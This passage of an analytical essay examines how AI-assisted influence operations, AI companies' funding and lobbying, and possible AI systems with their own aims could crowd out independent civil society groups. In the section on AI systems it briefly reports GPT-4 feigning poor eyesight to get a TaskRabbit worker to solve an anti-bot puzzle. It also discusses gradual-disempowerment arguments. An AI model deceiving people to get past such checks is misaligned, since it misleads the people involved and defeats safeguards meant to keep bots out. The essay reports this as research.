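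The Iranian operation also got its reach from institutions that real people had built. It used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its batches of social media comments, by contrast, drew few replies.

A third front group, the International Burke Institute, used other people's reputations. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts promoting the Israel-based think tank. The institute listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, as affiliates. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and much of the academic work on its website appeared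 to be copied. The people behind the institute could use these names without the power to close an organization, which Poland's government needed before it could hand the title of the newspaper *Tygodnik Powszechny* to PAX.

### Comments sent to public bodies

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against clean heat rules. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the Los Angeles Times later traced the comments to CiviClick, a firm that sells AI-powered advocacy tools. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the firm.

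The district's cybersecurity staff had already contacted a small number of the supposed authors, and five answered, according to Government Technology. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the letters in their names. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people, who also said they had sent nothing. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages, and the district says it received too few answers to draw a conclusion.

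The district is right that five answers prove little. Even if those five people were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the comments being false. The sample probably was not random, because people who never wrote may be more or less likely to answer such an inquiry than people who did. The denials still justify an investigation, and in March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to open one (CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026)). It is unclear whether the comments affected the vote, though one changed vote would have produced a tie.

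Activists have made similar allegations about comments to the San Francisco Bay Area's air district (CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents Identities* (2026)). A British service described by Planning Magazine instead lets a real citizen register an objection once, then sends it to every housing project under review. The citizen does object, so the comments are not fake, but they could still bury the views of people who write one letter about one project.

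The number of comments should matter less in American federal rulemaking. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments but not how many they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to answer public comments for the government, also note that a large volume can hide the few comments with useful information. A flood of comments can therefore crowd out independent groups even when officials ignore the count, because someone still has to find the expert comments among the rest.

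### Companies that build AI and fund civil society

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a company to raise money. When OpenAI proposed to change this structure, nonprofits, unions and civil rights groups formed a coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, to protect the charity's assets. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 per cent stake in the company. That stake made up most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets in January 2026. All but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

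In July 2025, OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* announced grants for nonprofits and community groups, following a report by a commission the company had convened. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 groups that December and added $9.5 million in 2026 (OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). In October 2026, it announced a second $50 million for 163 groups, an average of about $307,000 each. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says recipients may spend the money as they choose and use any company's AI or none.

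Vox Media noticed that several of the first recipients belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of OpenAI. The visible results do not fit co-optation well, although giving money to critics looks like it. One recipient, the faith-based organizing network PICO California, was due to receive $450,000. Its director said the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all such charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. In May 2026 the coalition again urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). It then said it had over 50 members, compared with more than 60 in January, but these figures are too rough to establish that any member left.

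The funding could also have less obvious effects. PICO also wants the Foundation to give more, as do critics such as Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation, who called the first grants "embarrassingly small". A group that campaigns for larger grants has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, much like the Palestinian and Russian groups Heiss describes. Some critics called a separate $2 million OpenAI programme to study AI's harms "grantwashing", fearing it would create conflicts of interest for researchers.

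OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defends the close link between charity and company, arguing that the company's success increases the money available for good causes. An opinion article in City Journal goes further, describing OpenAI as the victim of "something very like an extortion racket" in which activists and officials use the restructuring to extract money. Both sides can cite the fact that the fund came after public pressure, which could mean either that the company bought influence over its critics or that they gained influence over it.

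OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. It demanded internal communications and evidence of ties to Musk. Nonprofit leaders considered this intimidation. Recipients can contest a subpoena before a judge, which is much more protection than a Russian group has against the Justice Ministry, but a small charity may struggle to pay a lawyer.

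Both rounds of grants together equal less than 0.02 per cent of the roughly $590 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2024. They could matter more in the small field of groups that work on AI. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026), an initiative of several large foundations, offered $10 million for community projects, including ones that challenge AI. This gives critics a source of money other than the companies, but the offer was only a fifth the size of OpenAI's second round. Inside Philanthropy reports that Taylor has suggested the OpenAI Foundation could give about $1 billion in 2026.

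### Industry campaigns and regulatory capture

AI companies and their investors also pay for political campaigns. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry likes. Meta has run advertisements that present data centres as a benefit to farming towns. In February 2026, by contrast, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. These campaigns compete with independent groups for attention, but super PACs have to disclose their donors, so they are poor examples of groups that pretend to be independent.

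Birhane and colleagues study regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. They list 27 methods, including lobbying, funding research, and getting smaller firms to oppose a policy. They then looked for these methods in 100 news articles and found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot link the methods to any regulatory outcome, so the 89 per cent figure does not show how often companies captured regulators. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that researchers had collected themselves for their subject, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their choices, the two people who read each article picked exactly the same methods for 21 articles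 and had none in common for 35.

Two studies they cite are more useful on crowding out. One analyzed 1,000 articles on AI and found nobody from civil society among the 25 most-quoted people and organizations. The other found that technology company representatives supplied 67 per cent of quotations in *The New York Times* and civil society 6 per cent. Sponsorship need not be the reason, because companies announce the products and would be quoted often anyway. Sponsorship also does not always silence critics. Technology companies help to fund the conference that published Birhane and colleagues' paper, which calls capture an emergency.

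### AI systems with aims of their own

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have raised money and organized people, but for goals that people gave them. In 2025 the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, asked several agents to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in a month. Agents in the same experiment later organized a story reading in a San Francisco park with help from human volunteers, and 23 people came. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these cases are less reliable evidence of what they can do now.

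Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures even if no AI plots against them. They say these systems serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and striking, and because the systems depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Even a dictator needs enough people willing to staff the police. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Deliberate pressure would also weaken, because a strike by workers whom AI can replace does little harm to their employer.

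Kulveit and colleagues draw their closest historical comparison with states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. They also expect the problem to spread. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence governments and public opinion, and a government that redistributes AI's profits gains power over the people who receive them.

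Kulveit and colleagues say little directly about civil society, but their argument has serious implications for it. Solidarity won recognition in 1980 because Poland needed its shipyards working. Stalin restored the patriarchate partly because he needed believers' help in the war, and Chinese officials tolerated NGOs that could run services or warn them of discontent. A ruler who needed no cooperation or information from the public would have less reason to organize GONGOs or tolerate independent groups.

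The idea that AI could crowd out independent groups is still a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports it with an argument and historical comparisons, not measurements of institutions that have already stopped needing people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast so far, so the more doubtful step seems to be the claim that institutions become less responsive to people when they depend on them less. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, though it was already a democracy and still taxes its citizens heavily. The argument also applies to some groups more than others. A union's power comes from work its members can withhold, which AI could weaken by doing that work. But people join a choir or a congregation to take part, and AI cannot replace them without ending the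 activity.

### Powers a state has and an AI sponsor lacks

The table compares the three sponsors with an authoritarian state. The last column is conjecture.

| Power | Authoritarian state | People using AI for front groups | Companies that build AI | AI systems with their own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Can license, ban and grant monopolies | None | Can lobby and sue | None, and no legal right to own property |
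| Coercion | Police and prisons | Harassment | Costly lawsuits and subpoenas | Threats at most, unless people help |
| Jobs | Controls many careers | A few paid posts | Well-paid posts for experts | Could pay people for tasks |
| Money | Taxes | Whatever a backer provides | Billions of dollars | Little, unless people hand it over |
| Labour | Must recruit people | Cheap writing and translation | Cheap writing and analysis on a huge scale | Limited by access to computers |
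| Secrecy | Can keep its files closed for decades | False identities, but AI providers may see the work | Some disclosure rules, with gaps | Depends on how well people monitor it |

The most important difference is legal, since the Soviet unions, the Moscow Patriarchate and China's registered churches could rely on the state to close their rivals. An AI sponsor without state backing can only create new groups or infiltrate existing ones. Its closest precedents are zombie election monitors, which appeared alongside critical observers without replacing them, and infiltrators such as Poland's Patriot Priests. A state that uses AI is more dangerous because it has both cheap AI labour and the power to ban rivals.

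Using AI staff could give an AI sponsor more control over its front groups than states ever had over theirs. People in official bodies often escaped their sponsor's control. Members of Egypt's official unions joined the uprising of 2011, some Chinese union officials joined the protests of 1989, and some of the KGB's agents in Ukraine raised money for church repairs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build independent power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A front group with AI staff would be less likely to turn into a real association, but it would have no people to attend meetings in person.

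Using AI can make an operation harder to keep secret. The Russian operators wrote their internal reports in ChatGPT, and OpenAI published an account of the operation while it was still recent. Historians had to wait until the end of the Soviet Union to read comparable KGB reports.

### An illustration: donors who cannot recognize a fake

A sponsor could harm independent groups by creating so many fake ones that donors stop giving, even if it bans no groups and the fakes attract no members. In an invented example, a gift costs a donor 4. The donor values the result at 10 if the group is genuine and at 0 if it is fake, but cannot tell the groups apart and chooses at random. If a share p of the groups is genuine, the donor gains 10p − 4 on average, so giving is worthwhile only if more than 40 per cent of groups are genuine. If there are 100 genuine groups, 150 fake ones are enough to make giving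 no longer worthwhile.

| Groups asking for money | Check | Genuine share of groups the donor might fund | Average gain per gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 genuine | None | 100 per cent | 6 |
| 100 genuine, 150 fake | None | 40 per cent | 0 |
| 100 genuine, 150 fake | Stops four in five fakes | 77 per cent | 3.7 |
| 100 genuine, 750 fake | Stops four in five fakes | 40 per cent | 0 |
| 100 genuine, 150 fake | Stops four in five fakes and half the genuine groups | 63 per cent | 2.3 |

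In the second row, the genuine groups lose all their donations even if the fake ones collect nothing. A check that stops four in five fakes raises the number of fakes needed to end giving from 150 to 750.

However, the table leaves out the cost of the checks, and the donor has to check the fakes too. Suppose each check costs 1, there are F fakes, and the donor supports every group that passes. The donor's total gain is 1,000 − 4(100 + F/5) − (100 + F), or 500 − 1.8F, which falls below zero at 278 fakes. If ten donors split the cost of each check, that threshold rises to 656. This is an argument for something like the independent rating agencies that Naím proposed. AI can make both fakes and checks cheaper, so the outcome depends partly on which cost falls faster.

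Strict checks can also hurt the groups they are meant to protect. In the last row, giving is still worthwhile, but 50 genuine groups get nothing. These would probably include many small associations without paid staff or audited accounts, which also struggle with demanding registration rules.

Real donors do not choose at random. Someone who gives only to a food bank where a friend volunteers can ignore fake charities, however many there are. The example therefore fits online appeals and open grant competitions much better than it fits a collection in a parish church.

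### What could protect independent groups

Trust between people who meet in person is hard to fake. Most protesters in Leipzig in 1989 joined through friends, and invented supporters could not have replaced those friends. But meeting someone shows only that the person is real, not that their organization is independent. The Social Research Center's employees were real and sincere, and meeting them would have given people more reason to trust the centre.

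Exposure also helps, and OpenAI has closed several operations. But others may have gone undetected, and each company can see only how people use its own models. Exposure can also hurt genuine groups, because once officials know that some letters are fake, they have an excuse to dismiss real ones. The Renovationists did similar damage when they made later church reformers look like police agents.

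Other AI systems could help detect fake groups and comments by clustering near-identical comments or contacting a proper sample of their supposed authors. But governments may use similar tools to identify independent groups. Chinese officials already use AI to find unregistered associations.

AI may also strengthen small groups, which are often short of staff. The OpenAI Foundation reports that the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina used AI in its back office while helping schools get public money for mental health services. Partner schools doubled their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and tripled the number of students who received services. The newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search. Both examples come from the funder, and the schools' results could owe more to the institute's expertise than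 to AI. Still, even modest help could matter, since the independent union in the threshold example stalled because it was one recruit short.
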